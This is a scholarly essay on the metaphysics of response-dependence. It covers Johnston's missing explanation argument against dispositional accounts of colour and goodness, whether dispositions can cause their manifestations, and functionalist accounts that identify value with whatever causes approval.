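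Johnston has another reason to doubt that judgements of value are about dispositions. If I conclude from my own delight that Yo-Yo Ma's cello tone is disposed to ravish hearers, I am generalizing from one case to everybody. Even if I conclude only that it is disposed to ravish me, I am guessing that nothing unusual about the occasion caused my delight. He calls this speculative psychology. The judgement that Ma's tone is ravishing doesn't seem speculative in this way, and Johnston compares it to the judgement that the tone has no vibrato.

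The point about unusual occasions isn't very strong, because I also assume that nothing unusual is going on when I judge that a tomato is red. It is more plausible that someone who calls the tone ravishing isn't predicting anything about other listeners. A dispositional theorist has to say either that the speaker is doing so without noticing, or that the relevant disposition is only a disposition to affect the speaker.

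Johnston later came to rely less on the missing explanation argument. In 1998 he used it to defeat the view that experience presents a quality to us under a mode of presentation. By 2001 he thought he could show without it that this view was circular, though he admitted that his proof needed a longer defence of the idea that properties form a hierarchy. If that defence fails, or if Carman is right that the circularity is harmless, Johnston needs the missing explanation argument again.

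### The 1998 version

Johnston's new version of the argument is about why people are disposed to see a thing as red, so nobody can take it to be about manifestation. Carman sets it out for disgust. Applied to colour, it starts with an explanation:

1. This tomato is red.
2. When a thing is red, standard perceivers in standard conditions are disposed to see it as red.
3. So standard perceivers in standard conditions are disposed to see this tomato as red.

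We can call the general statement about red things and standard perceivers the *link*. The explanation seems empirical, like the explanation that people who eat a certain mushroom are disposed to fall ill because it contains a poison. Someone had to examine the mushroom to find the poison and then learn what the poison does to people. Similarly, we have to observe the tomato to know that it is red, and the link seems to be a contingent truth about human eyes.

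The argument then brings in the dispositional account:

4. It is a priori and necessary that x is red if and only if x is disposed to look red to all actual and possible appropriate perceivers in standard conditions.
5. It is a priori and necessary that standard perceivers are appropriate perceivers.
6. So it is a priori and necessary that when a thing is red, standard perceivers in standard conditions are disposed to see it as red.
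7. But this is a contingent truth that we know by observation.
8. So the dispositional account is false.

If the account were true, the link between the tomato's being red and people's disposition to see it as red would follow from what "red" means. We couldn't then cite the link as something we had learned about people, and we would lose the empirical explanation of why they have that disposition.

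The argument mentions two groups of perceivers because they have different roles. Standard perceivers are people we can study, such as those with ordinary eyesight. Appropriate perceivers are the ones whose responses settle what is red. They include merely possible perceivers, presumably so that the colour of a tomato doesn't depend on who happens to exist. The link can be empirical only if it is about people we can study, but the dispositional account has to be about perceivers whose responses count. To connect the two, the argument needs the premise that standard perceivers are appropriate.

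Carman's own version differs in two places. She says the actual appropriate subjects are standard subjects, but the argument depends on the converse, that standard subjects are appropriate. She also concludes that it would be a priori and necessary that something like decaying meat is disposed to appear disgusting to standard subjects, so we could know what is disgusting without experiencing it. This doesn't follow. We know a priori that all widows have been married, but we can't tell a priori who is a widow. Likewise, the dispositional account would make it a priori that red things look red to standard perceivers, but we would still have to look at a tomato to find out whether it was red.

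With its conclusion corrected, the argument no longer substitutes one statement for another after "because", so it doesn't rely on the substitution principle, and examples like the carpenter's frame don't affect it. It depends instead on whether we know the link by observation. The two sides already disagreed about nearly the same question, because a defender of the dispositional account thinks that red, unlike square, has an a priori connection with how things look to us. Johnston therefore needs an independent reason to think the link is empirical. His claim about sensing might provide one, since if sensing is receptivity, our readiness to see red things as red ought to be a further fact about us that their redness helps to explain.

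### Miller's weaker condition

Miller (2001) replies to this claim about sensing in *The missing-explanation argument revisited*. According to Yates, Miller argues that we can sense redness even if the possession reading of Johnston's premise is false. For us to sense redness, it may be enough that things look red because they are disposed to look red.

Carman's discussion of McDowell suggests how this could be enough. A tomato's looking red to me at noon is different from its being such as to look red. The tomato was such as to look red before I came into the kitchen, and it would have been even if I had stayed away. My experience can therefore reveal something that doesn't depend on *that experience*, even if it depends on how people are disposed to respond to tomatoes. Johnston's own 1992 account of our acquaintance with magenta was similar. López De Sa (2013) also holds in *The Aposteriori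 Response-Dependence of the Colors* that colour experiences give us access to the dispositional nature of colours.

However, Miller's condition isn't sufficient for sensing. If a tea gives people pleasant hallucinations because it is disposed to do so, it meets a parallel condition, but people who drink it don't sense its hallucinogenic power. Miller can accept this, since he claims only that Johnston's condition isn't necessary. He could add, for example, that the experience has to seem to be an experience of the thing. When the tomato looks red, the experience seems to be of the tomato, but a drinker's hallucination of a garden doesn't seem to be of the tea.

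Johnston and Miller disagree about how independent a quality must be for us to sense it. Miller thinks it can be enough that the quality doesn't depend on the particular experience I am having, while Johnston thinks the quality must also explain why we are disposed to have such experiences. The thermometer makes Johnston's view attractive, but temperature does many things besides affecting thermometers, such as melting ice and making metal expand. If we insist that colour must be like temperature in this respect, we are close to assuming that colour isn't response-dependent, which the argument was supposed to prove.

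On Miller's view, I can sense the tomato's redness even if nothing is red *before* people are disposed to see it as red. His reply therefore weakens Johnston's main reason for thinking that there is an explanation for response-dependent accounts to leave out. It doesn't show that there is no such explanation, because the link between being red and people's disposition to see something as red may still strike us as something people have learned about tomatoes and eyes.

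### Whether the explanation was ever empirical

Jussi Haukioja replied in 2006 that the explanation in Johnston's new version is not empirical, and only looks that way because of how Johnston sets up the case.

For example, a paint company might choose a panel of colour testers by asking applicants to sort coloured chips and hiring only those who sort them correctly. Someone who knows the members of the panel by name, but not how the company chose them, could discover that they can tell red from green. Someone who knows them only as the people who passed the test already knows this. "Standard perceivers" may be ambiguous in a similar way. The link sounds like a discovery if we think of standard perceivers as a particular group of human beings, but not if we think of them as people who see colours properly.

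The link could have been false, but it may still be a priori, because some truths are both contingent and a priori. In Saul Kripke's example, someone decides that a "metre" is the length of a certain bar at a certain time. That person knows without measuring that the bar is one metre long at that time, although it would have been longer if someone had heated it. A dispositional theorist could say something similar about "red". If a thing is red when it is disposed to look red to standard perceivers as they actually are, we don't need a survey to know that red things look red to standard perceivers. But the link could still have been false, because standard perceivers could have been colour-blind. On this version of the account, it is a priori but not necessary that standard perceivers are appropriate. The theorist can therefore agree with Johnston that the link is contingent and deny only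 that we know it by observation.

Johnston might point out that we test people's eyesight, and that scientists had to discover colour blindness. But testing a child's colour vision shows only whether the child is a standard perceiver, not whether standard perceivers see red things as red, because we already assumed that they do when we designed the test.

Suppose, more radically, that surgeons swapped everyone's experiences of red and green overnight, so that grass looked the way post boxes used to look. Yates reports that many people would say that grass was still green but now looked red. If they are right, the surgery would break the link, and we would find this out by observation. A theorist who ties "red" to how people actually see can agree with them, because the imaginary surgery doesn't change how people actually see. Yates doesn't share this intuition about colour. He is willing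 to say that the grass would have become red, in which case the surgery wouldn't break the link.

Whether Haukioja's reply works depends on what we mean by "standard". If standard perceivers are those who see colours correctly, he is right that the link isn't empirical. If they are people with three working kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the retina, the link is empirical, but it isn't a priori that standard perceivers are appropriate, because nobody could learn which cells matter just by understanding the word "red". Either way, one of Johnston's premises is false.

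Johnston's argument is stronger if "standard" means "statistically normal". The dispositional theorist has to describe the relevant perceivers in independent terms, and this is the usual way to do it. The account then implies that we can know without observation that red things look red to most people in daylight. Johnston can reply that this is a fact about most people that we learned by observing them. Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, thinks that Johnston is right about the usual formulation of response-dependence but that a better one escapes the argument. But a defender of the usual formulation can insist that it is a priori that red things look red to most people, and the 1998 version gives Johnston little to say in response.

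López De Sa's view suggests another reply. He thinks a property is response-dependent when a suitable biconditional holds because of the property's nature, and that whether it does is largely an empirical question. A defender of this view can agree that the link is a discovery. The biconditional's truth would follow from the nature of redness and of the perceivers in question, but we wouldn't know this just by understanding the word "red".

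### Who the standard judges are

A version of the 1998 argument applied to goodness would begin with the claims that the nurse's act is good and that, when an act is good, standard judges are disposed to approve of it under suitable conditions. Together, these claims would explain why standard judges are disposed to approve of the nurse's act. But the approval account would make the link between goodness and the approval of standard judges a priori, so the empirical explanation would be missing.

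We know roughly who the standard perceivers of colour are, because we can check whether someone's eyes work. Carman observes that we have no comparable organ to check for disgust or beauty. She counts as standard anyone without severe perceptual, emotional or psychological problems, and she excludes abnormal conditions such as being drugged or close to starvation. Standard subjects can still disagree a great deal. Two people may both have good hearing and love music, yet only one may find Elgar's cello concerto ethereally beautiful. The one who does points to the chords and the timpani roll, while the other complains that English Romantic music is schmaltzy. Carman concludes that standard subjects needn't all be appropriate ones, so the argument fails for disgust and beauty even if it works for colour.

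She also suggests that reading "decaying meat is disgusting" as "decaying meat is disgusting *to me*" preserves the empirical observation. But we can repeat the argument for the qualified statement. If being disgusting to me is being disposed to disgust me, it is a priori that things that are disgusting to me are disposed to disgust me. The resulting explanation, that the meat is disposed to disgust me because it is disgusting to me, sounds empty even before we accept any theory. So adding "to me" does protect the dispositional theorist, but only because the qualified statement gave no explanation for the theory to rule out.

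Johnston can't accept this qualification for beauty, because he thinks that people who are unmoved by something really beautiful are missing something. But if most people can miss a certain kind of beauty, the link fails, because statistically normal people aren't disposed to find every beautiful thing beautiful. The same goes for goodness if most people can fail to appreciate a good act even when they know the facts. If standard judges are instead people who recognise goodness when they meet it, the link is true but trivial, so it shouldn't be called a discovery.

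Perhaps standard judges are people who know the facts, have no stake in the matter and can imagine what the act was like for everyone involved. It isn't trivial that such people approve of good acts. But it is hard to see how we could learn this by observation, as Johnston's argument requires. We could collect their verdicts, but to compare them with what is good we would have to rely on our own moral judgements.

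Even well-informed and impartial people may disagree because they care about different things. Yates describes a case from Railton's cloning society, where people no longer care about biological kinship. Ed was cloned from Ethan, but they grew up apart, and one day they share a taxi without knowing that they are related. The third passenger, Bill, would be better company for Ed. Railton seems to expect us to feel some approval of Ed talking to Ethan, but also to agree that from Ed's point of view it would be better to talk to Bill. We can't say whether standard judges would approve of Ed ignoring Ethan until we decide whether the standard judges are people like us or people like Ed. Even if we knew everything about how both populations respond, we still might not know which response to count.

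Johnston's condition on sensing is also harder to justify for value than for colour. If, as Wedgwood suggests, feelings can reveal values without our literally sensing them, the approval theorist may not have to meet that condition, even if Johnston is right about what sensing requires. Menzies and Pettit's reply is therefore more secure for goodness than for red.

The uncertainty about standard judges is also a problem for the approval account. The account has to describe normal people and suitable conditions in independent terms, and it implies that we can know a priori that such people would approve of whatever is good. But people who understand the word "good" do wonder whether most of their neighbours, even when informed and disinterested, approve of the right things. The corresponding claim about colour is more tempting, because it is hard to take seriously the idea that most red things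 don't look red to people with ordinary eyesight in daylight. Yates is willing to accept that grass would turn red if everyone's eyesight changed, but he is less sure that cruelty would become good if everyone came to approve of it. Approval theorists therefore have even more need than colour theorists to explain how we could know their biconditional a priori, whether or not goodness explains approval.

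## Whether a property defined by responses can cause them

Menzies and Pettit distinguish having a disposition from showing it. Given this distinction, approval theorists can say that people approve of the nurse's act because it is disposed to draw their approval. Yates points out that this explanation may be false, and perhaps couldn't have been true, even though it doesn't misuse language. If the "because" is causal, the explanation requires that a disposition can cause the response that defines it.

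### Opium's power to bring sleep

In Molière's comedy *Le Malade imaginaire*, a would-be doctor has to explain why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it contains a "dormitive virtue", a power whose nature is to put the senses to sleep. This is a bad answer because anyone who asks the question already knows opium has this power. McKitrick (1999) gives a better one in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*. Opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble substances the body makes and bind to the same receptors in the brain.

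But suppose a guest falls asleep at dinner and the others wonder why. They would learn a good deal from being told "He drank something that puts people to sleep", since they might otherwise have thought he was bored. So the doctor's answer can help explain why a particular person fell asleep, even though it doesn't explain why opium has its power.

Bradley (2012), in *Functionalism and The Independence Problems*, imagines a very simple theory on which pain is just the property that causes wincing. On this theory, "she winced because she was in pain" means that she winced because she had the property that causes wincing. This explanation still rules out a mad scientist controlling her muscles by pressing a button, because it places the cause inside her, and a freak firing of her nerves, because pain is a state that routinely causes wincing. It also gives us reason to look inside her for a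 fuller explanation. "They approved because it was good" is less helpful about where to look, since a disposition to draw approval depends on people as well as on the act.

Explanations of this sort can also be too easy to give. Bradley discusses an example from Jerry Fodor, in which we could explain how people answer questions correctly by saying that they have a universal question-answering device in their heads. This places the cause in the head, but we learn almost nothing about how people get the answers right.

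Bradley thinks that realistic theories are less vulnerable to this complaint. Pain causes anxiety and calls for help as well as wincing, so when we explain a wince by pain, we connect it with many other things. The approval account gives goodness only one defining effect, which makes it like the simple theory of pain. A richer account might define goodness by gratitude, trust and imitation as well as approval. "They approved because it was good" would then imply that they were also likely to trust the nurse. Bradley acknowledges that his own version of response-dependence, which he modelled on such theories to escape Johnston's argument, faces the charge that its explanations are empty.

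### The argument from definitions

An explanation can be informative without citing a cause. McKitrick imagines a boy who owns a white baseball and a yellow foam ball. If we know this, "the white ball hit the window" helps to explain why the window broke, though the whiteness of the ball didn't break anything. She calls a property causally *relevant* if it is apt for mention in a causal explanation, and causally *efficacious* if it makes a difference to what happens. Frank Jackson grants that a glass's fragility is relevant to its breaking, since we learn from it that the breaking wasn't due to some peculiarity in the way the glass was struck. But he denies that the fragility is efficacious.

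In one argument for this view, Ned Block observes that if "dormitivity" means a property that causes sleep, then dormitivity guarantees sleep by definition, so we have no reason to suppose that there is also a causal connection. The general form of the argument, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is that having a disposition conceptually guarantees its manifestation in the right conditions, and a conceptual guarantee isn't a causal connection.

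McKitrick replies that a statement can be true by definition and still report a causal connection. For example, "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but if the cause was a dropped match, the match still started the fire. Bradley adds that causation connects things in the world, not the words that a definition connects. He gives a simplified history of the term "dark energy", in which scientists find that the expansion of the universe is speeding up and use the term for whatever is responsible. It is then true by definition that dark energy, if it exists, speeds up the expansion, but scientists needed observation to find out that anything does.

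These examples answer Block, but they help the approval account less. We can describe the match without mentioning the fire, and physicists hope to describe dark energy without mentioning the expansion. If goodness is a disposition to draw approval, though, we can't say what goodness is without mentioning approval. We can describe the disposition's ground without mentioning approval, for instance as the relief of someone's fear, but an account that identified goodness with that ground would be a different one.

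### Hume's demand that causes be distinct from effects

David Hume held that a cause and its effect must be distinct, and that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. As Jackson understands this, what a thing causes is never part of its nature. An injection must cause death to be correctly called a "lethal injection", but the same substance might have been harmless under different laws of nature. Jackson argues that fragility is different, because under any laws, every fragile thing has some property that would make it break when dropped. If fragility itself caused the breaking, it would be a cause necessarily connected to its effect.

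McKitrick replies that a fragile thing must have *some* property that would cause it to break, but this doesn't have to be its fragility. Fragility might be the cause in some cases and only the molecular structure in others, so it wouldn't be necessary that fragility causes breaking. She also doubts Hume's principle. It isn't obvious that a particle could be negatively charged without being disposed to repel other negatively charged particles, and some philosophers, such as Sydney Shoemaker, think that every property has its causal powers essentially.

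Bradley agrees that anyone who defines properties by their effects should reject Hume's principle. He thinks this is less of a problem than critics suppose, because even if pain necessarily causes wincing, there could have been a world without pain, and the fundamental laws of physics could still have been different.

The connection between goodness and approval may not be necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fragile glass that wouldn't break if struck, because someone has packed it carefully. Similarly, a fire alarm might interrupt an impartial person who has begun to think about the nurse's act, before they form any attitude to it. If the disposition allows for such interruptions, it doesn't guarantee approval even under suitable conditions. Approval theorists could say that conditions with fire alarms aren't suitable, but the more interruptions they exclude, the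 closer they come to the necessary connection that Hume's principle forbids.

### Whether the ground does all the work

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, argue that dispositions are "causally impotent" without relying on Hume's principle. They claim that every disposition has a ground and is distinct from that ground. Crystal and eggshell are both fragile but have different structures, so fragility can't be identical to both structures. When a crystal glass breaks, the blow and the glass's structure are enough to explain the breaking without any other property of the glass, so its fragility is not a cause of the breaking.

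We can say the same about approval. People approve of the nurse's act because it relieved someone's fear, and they approve of a fair verdict because the judge ignored who the parties were. If these features are enough to produce the approval, the disposition to elicit approval that the act and the verdict share does not help cause it.

According to Yates, Pargetter argued in 1988 that moral properties can't be both response-dependent and perceptible, because dispositions don't cause anything. Yates thinks this could be a serious problem, since if dispositions cause nothing, we seem to project response-dependent properties onto the world rather than detect them there.

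This conclusion seems too strong. A glass is fragile even if its structure alone causes it to break, and we can find out that it is fragile by breaking others like it. People's approval could likewise be good evidence that an act has the disposition, even if only the ground caused them to approve. Pargetter's argument is more damaging to a dispositional theory of colour, since approval theorists needn't claim that we literally sense goodness.

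Approval theorists could also deny that dispositions are distinct from their grounds. McKitrick considers the view that a disposition is the property of having one or other of its grounds. This is plausible for the power of opiates to relieve pain, because opiates differ in structure but all bind to the same receptors. It is much less plausible for provocativeness. A thing's colour, movement or smell might provoke an animal, and it is hard to believe that "red or swaying or smelling of blood" is a property that figures in causal laws. Goodness seems more like provocativeness, since the features that make people approve of a kindness, a verdict and a chair have little in common.

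Another way is to say that this particular glass's fragility is identical to its structure, although fragility in general isn't. McKitrick objects with an example adapted from Stephen Yablo. A crude scale shows only whether a parcel weighs more than 20 pounds, and someone puts a 21-pound parcel on it. If this parcel's weighing over 20 pounds is identical to its weighing 21 pounds, then by the same reasoning so is its weighing under 30 pounds. It would follow, absurdly, that the parcel tipped the scale by weighing under 30 pounds.

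McKitrick prefers to reject the assumption that if one property is enough to produce an effect, no other property can help to cause it. When a 21-pound parcel tips a scale, it seems right to say that it did so by weighing 21 pounds, and also by weighing more than 20. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Schaffer similarly argues that effects routinely have more causes than they need. When a big rock breaks a window, for example, either half of the rock would have been enough.

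The parcel may not be a close enough parallel, though. We can say what it is to weigh more than 20 pounds without mentioning scales. On the approval account, goodness is more like the property of being disposed to tip this scale, and it is odd to say that a parcel tipped the scale by being disposed to tip it. But it is hard to show that this is false and not just odd without an agreed account of what lets a property cause something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKitrick later surveyed the existing accounts and found that the most plausible ones gave no clear reason to deny that dispositions can be causes.

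### Explaining without causing

Jackson and Pettit's idea of *program explanation* offers a way to accept that goodness is causally idle and still use it to explain approval. They argue that a property can explain an effect by ensuring that a cause of it is present. In one of their examples, a sealed glass jar of boiling water cracks. The immediate cause is that certain molecules struck the glass hard at a certain spot. The boiling didn't itself strike the glass, but it ensured that some molecules would hit it hard enough to crack it. Someone who knew only which molecules struck the glass wouldn't know that it would have cracked even if those molecules had missed.

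A moral realist might say that goodness works like the boiling, by ensuring that an act has some feature or other that people approve of, such as relieving fear or treating people fairly. Miller considered this reply to Harman's argument that moral facts don't help explain our moral beliefs. He concluded that the reply fails, because someone with unlimited knowledge could do without moral explanations.

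Nelson defends the realist in *Moral realism and program explanation* (2007). Suppose God knows which other molecules would have struck the jar if the ones that cracked it had missed. God can then explain, without mentioning that the water was boiling, why those others would have cracked the jar, and it follows that the jar would have cracked anyway. Nelson replies that this doesn't by itself explain why the jar would have cracked anyway, because we don't explain everything that follows from what we explain. For example, every statement logically entails that two and two make four, but facts about molecules don't explain that.

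The arithmetic shows that explanations don't always carry over in this way, but they may still do so in the case of the jar, where the molecules are obviously relevant to whether the glass would have cracked. Nelson suspects that only a general fact can explain a general fact, but he doesn't argue for this.

*Moral realism and program explanation* credits Todd Buras with a further argument. Heat is very closely connected to the motion of molecules, yet explanations that mention boiling seem to give us information that facts about molecules don't. Moral properties are less closely connected to the facts beneath them, so moral explanations should be even more likely to add something. But the looser connection is also a disadvantage, because a program explanation works only if the higher-level property guarantees that a cause is present. In the case of the jar, physics and the strength of the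 glass provide that guarantee. A realist would need to explain what provides the guarantee for goodness.

On the approval account, a good act is by definition disposed to draw approval, so something about the act, together with what people are like, will lead them to approve. However, Jackson and Pettit treat fragility as an exception among their examples. They say that someone who understands how a glass's molecular structure made it break would learn nothing more from knowing that it was fragile. If goodness is a disposition, it is presumably an exception too. A psychologist who understood exactly how the relief of the patient's fear led people to approve would learn nothing more about their approval from hearing that the act was good.

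Program explanation therefore lets approval theorists say how goodness explains approval in everyday life, when we don't know the details. It doesn't help them explain why an act is disposed to draw approval, since "it has a disposition which ensures that it has a ground" already assumes the disposition. A realist who distinguishes goodness from the disposition doesn't have this problem. So if moral program explanations work, they support Johnston's premise that things are disposed to draw approval because they are good.

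### Whether the explanations go round in a circle

On the approval account, the nurse's act is good because people would approve of it. But we also say that people approve of it because it is good. These two claims seem circular, which is a natural objection to the account, though Johnston's argument doesn't rely on it. Whether they are circular depends on whether an act's goodness consists in the approval people actually give it or in its disposition to draw approval.

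Consider first an account based on actual approvals:

> x is good if and only if at least fifty people have approved of x.

Suppose eighty people in a town hear about the nurse, one after another, and all approve. The patient's daughter is the third to hear. On this account, the act becomes good only when the fiftieth person approves, so its goodness can't have caused the daughter to approve. Her approval is also one of those that make the act good, so saying that she approved because the act was good would make her approval one of its own causes.

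Goodness could still explain the later approvals. The sixtieth person might approve because so many others already have, just as people buy a book because it is a bestseller. The book is a bestseller because people bought it, but the explanation isn't circular, since those were earlier purchases. The earlier buyers must have had some other reason to buy it.

The approval account avoids this problem because it concerns what people would approve of. (Adding "actual" doesn't change this, since it only fixes whose dispositions count.) The act was disposed to draw approval before the daughter heard about it. Her approval depends on the act's goodness, not the other way around. Similarly, a glass breaks because it is fragile, and its fragility doesn't depend on its breaking.

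Suppose we understand the disposition as a simple "would" statement, so that the act is good partly because the daughter would approve if she knew the facts. Once she knows the facts and approves, her approval alone might seem to make this statement true. Her approval would then help to make the act good after all.

Lewis's analysis of dispositions avoids this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it has some intrinsic property that would combine with the blow to cause the breaking, provided the glass kept that property long enough. The glass has this property before anyone strikes it. A similar analysis of an act's disposition to win approval would also have to mention what people are like, but they are already that way before they hear about the act.

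### The comparison with laws of nature

A defender of the account based on actual approvals might say that its circle is harmless, because approval explains goodness constitutively while goodness explains approval causally. Philosophers have similarly defended *Humean* theories of laws of nature, on which laws are just patterns in what happens. According to Lewis, a generalisation is a law if it belongs to the system of truths that best combines simplicity with coverage of what happens. Individual events therefore help make a generalisation a law, but we also use laws to explain individual events.

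Barry Loewer replied to this objection that events explain laws *metaphysically*, by helping to make them laws, while laws explain events *scientifically*. He held that because these are different kinds of explanation, there is no circle. Lange argued in 2013 that the two kinds can be linked, as he recounts in *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature* (2023). If a flame containing sodium salt burns yellow, this helps to make it a law that all such flames burn yellow, and the law explains why this flame burns yellow. Lange concluded that on a Humean theory, the flame's burning yellow helps to explain itself.

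Harjit Bhogal and Callum Duguid deny that the explanations form a chain. They think science explains an event by fitting it into a simple pattern that covers many events. A single flame isn't such a pattern, so it doesn't explain events just because the law does.

We could read "the daughter approved because it was good" in the same way, as saying that her approval fits a wider pattern of approval in the town. Duguid gives the example of someone who sits at the back of a lecture theatre because all the cool kids sit there. Lange replies that the pattern may not explain this. Perhaps whatever draws the other cool kids to the back draws this one too, or perhaps the person isn't cool and wants to look it. Similarly, if the daughter approved "because everyone did", either something about the act moved them all or she was following the others. Either way, a pattern that includes her own approval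 doesn't explain why she approved.

Lange has since offered an argument in which both steps are metaphysical, so Loewer's distinction doesn't block it:

1. That this flame burns yellow helps to make it a law, and not a mere accident, that all flames containing sodium salt burn yellow.
2. That this generalisation is a law helps to give it the power to explain why this flame burns yellow.
3. So that this flame burns yellow helps to give the generalisation the power to explain why this flame burns yellow.

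The words "and not a mere accident" are important because Humeans are committed to saying that a yellow flame helps to make a true generalisation a *law*, by adding to what the generalisation covers. Everyone can agree that the flame helps to make the generalisation true, and this is harmless. One flame among millions may make no difference by itself to whether the generalisation is a law, but Lange needs only the claim that it helps.

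A Humean can accept the conclusion but deny that it is a problem, because the flame doesn't *depend* on the law that explains it. Duguid says that Humean laws "are not responsible for anything". Lange answers that if laws aren't responsible for what happens, they don't explain it.

Someone who holds that goodness both consists in actual approvals and causes them can't give this reply, because a cause is responsible for its effect. On this view, the daughter's approval helps to make the act good, and the act's goodness is supposed to give it the power to win her approval. Her approval would then help to give the act the power to win that same approval, which is the kind of circle Lange describes. The approval account avoids this circle because it holds that her approval does nothing to make the act good, so it doesn't have to say whether constitutive and causal explanations can be combined.

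## Accounts that identify value with whatever causes the response

If an act's disposition to draw approval can't cause approval, some other feature of the act must. One way to repair the approval account is to identify goodness with that feature. People would then approve of the nurse's act because it was good, in the literal sense that its goodness caused their approval. We would still use our approval to pick out which feature goodness is.

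### From behaviourism to functionalism

The better formulation of response-dependence that Bradley proposed in 2011 identifies value with whatever causes the response. It differs from the usual formulation as functionalism differs from behaviourism in the philosophy of mind. Behaviourists held that to be in pain is to be disposed to behave in certain ways, such as wincing, whereas functionalists hold that pain is the state that causes this behaviour.

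Suppose a dentist asks why a patient is disposed to wince, and an assistant answers that the patient is in pain. If behaviourism is true, the answer means that the patient is disposed to wince because he is disposed to wince. If functionalism is true, it means that he is disposed to wince because he is in the state that causes wincing, and the dentist can look for that state.

We can set out two accounts of goodness in the same way and make Johnston's substitution in each. (The second row leaves out "from normal people under suitable conditions" to save space.)

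| | Approval account | Functionalist account |
|---|---|---|
| The biconditional | x is good if and only if x is disposed to draw approval from normal people under suitable conditions. | x is good if and only if x has the property that disposes things to draw approval from normal people under suitable conditions. |
| What "some things are disposed to draw approval because they are good" becomes | Some things are disposed to draw approval because they are disposed to draw approval. | Some things are disposed to draw approval because they have the property that disposes things to draw approval. |

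For Johnston's argument to work, the substitution must produce a statement that is false a priori. The functionalist version is only uninformative, like "the cause of the fire caused the fire", which is true.

The new explanation is partly empirical, though a critic might complain that it is too safe to be. Bradley answers a similar complaint about "pain causes wincing" with a device from Rudolf Carnap, who split such claims in two. The first part is that there is a property that causes wincing, which we can learn only by observation. The second is that if there is such a property, then pain causes wincing, which is true by definition. We can split the claim about goodness in the same way. It isn't a priori that any property disposes things to draw approval, because people might have approved of whatever they happened to hear about after lunch. So we still learn only a little from "because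 it was good", namely that there is such a property and that the nurse's act has it.

Whether the functionalist account escapes Johnston's argument depends on what we mean by "the property". Cohen (2020), in *Color*, defends a theory on which red is the property that disposes its bearers to look red, and he compares being red to being a can-opener. A can-opener may be made of steel or gold, or be a mile long, provided it opens cans. Red things may likewise differ greatly in their physical make-up, but they all have some structure or other that makes them look red.

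If goodness is like this, to be good is to have some feature or other that disposes a thing to draw approval. But if every disposition has a ground, a thing has such a feature if and only if it is disposed to draw approval. The functionalist account is then equivalent to the approval account, a priori and necessarily, so Johnston can use his substitution principle to swap one for the other and still derive his solecism. To block this move, we have to identify goodness with the ground itself, such as the relief of someone's fear, rather than with having some ground or other.

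### How a word gets its property

Philip Pettit and Frank Jackson have developed accounts of this kind. Pettit (2003), in *Looks as Powers*, takes redness to be whatever property of things makes them look red, which may be how much light of different wavelengths their surfaces reflect. The fact that these things look red explains only why "red" is our word for the property, and is not part of what the property is.

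Pettit argues for this from the way we learn to use "red". He thinks that learning the word this way is also enough for us to know the biconditional for red a priori. We don't need to think of redness as a power to cause sensations, and most people have probably never thought of it that way. Following Robert Stalnaker, Pettit distinguishes saying what a word stands for from saying what *makes* it stand for that, and only the second involves our responses.

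"Water" may work similarly. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (Vallentyne 1995) adapts an example from Saul Kripke in which we use "water" for stuff with the same chemical structure as the clear stuff that we drink and that flows in rivers. We single out H₂O partly by the facts that we drink it and that it flows in rivers, but it has no necessary connection with either. It would still be water if nobody drank it and something else flowed in the rivers.

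On the matching account of value, "good" names the property that actually causes normal people to approve under suitable conditions. Suppose this property is the relief of suffering. Then the goodness of the nurse's act causes people to approve of it. Its goodness also explains why the act was disposed to draw approval before anyone heard about it, since goodness is the ground of that disposition. So "because it was good" correctly answers both questions that Menzies and Pettit distinguished.

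The word "actually" means that our responses as they are fix what "good" names, and "good" keeps that reference when we talk about other possible situations. If everyone had enjoyed cruelty, the relief of suffering would have drawn no approval, but it would still have been good. "A thing is good if and only if it is disposed to draw approval" is therefore a priori but not necessary, so Johnston's principle does not apply to it, since the principle covers only equivalences that are both.

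The standard repair to the approval account uses "actual" to fix whose approval counts, but goodness is still a disposition, so Johnston's argument still applies. Accounts that identify value with whatever causes the response instead use "actual" to fix which property we are talking about. Bradley mentions the same option for pain, which would then be whatever state causes wincing in the actual world, such as the firing of certain nerve fibres.

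Jackson's version for ethics uses a whole body of beliefs instead of the single response used by the approval account. As Yablo explains it in *Red, Bitter, Best*, we start with "folk morality", the moral theory implicit in what people ordinarily think, and consider the mature form it would reach after debate and critical reflection. "Right" names the property that fits the mature theory's claims about rightness.

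Yablo objects that folk morality might develop badly. Future moralists might rely on poor analogies or give in to self-interest, and nobody now thinks we should defer to them whatever happens. Jackson could reply that only *reasonable* development counts, but then he has to say what "reasonable" names. By his own method, it names whatever fits our mature theory of reasonableness, which is the theory we would reach by developing our present one reasonably. The simpler account has the same problem if "suitable conditions" can only be described as those in which people respond reasonably.

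### Good things with little in common

The account so far has assumed that one property causes all our approval, which is unlikely. People approve of the nurse's act because it relieved someone's fear, of a verdict because the judge ignored who the parties were, and of a chair because it supports the back.

Vallentyne considers a similar case for wrongness. People might disapprove of actions because they cause pain, deceive someone or break an agreement. In that case, he proposes, wrongness is the disjunction of these features, the property of having at least one of them. This disjunction is trivially an attribute on his view, because he counts anything that a thing can have as an attribute. He concedes that it may not be one if we count only properties that mark real divisions in nature. For example, things that have a mass of exactly two kilograms or a speed of exactly twenty kilometres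 an hour don't seem to form a real kind.

But if goodness is this disjunction, the disjunction has to cause approval as well as exist. People seem to have been moved by the nurse's act having relieved fear, not by its having either relieved fear or ignored who the parties were or supported the back. According to Yablo, Jackson thinks that disjunctive properties can be causes if they are not *excessively* disjunctive. To judge this, Yablo borrows a test from Lewis, which asks whether a property is much less natural than the alternatives that make it up. Being charged is a perfectly natural property, even though it is being either positively or negatively charged. Likewise, nobody thinks of roundness as a mere list of the countless microscopic forms it takes.

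Goodness might be one natural property that takes many forms. We would then need to say what the kindness, the verdict and the chair have in common without mentioning how anyone responds to them, as we can for round things by describing their shape. If all they have in common is that something about each wins our approval, goodness looks like a can-opener property again.

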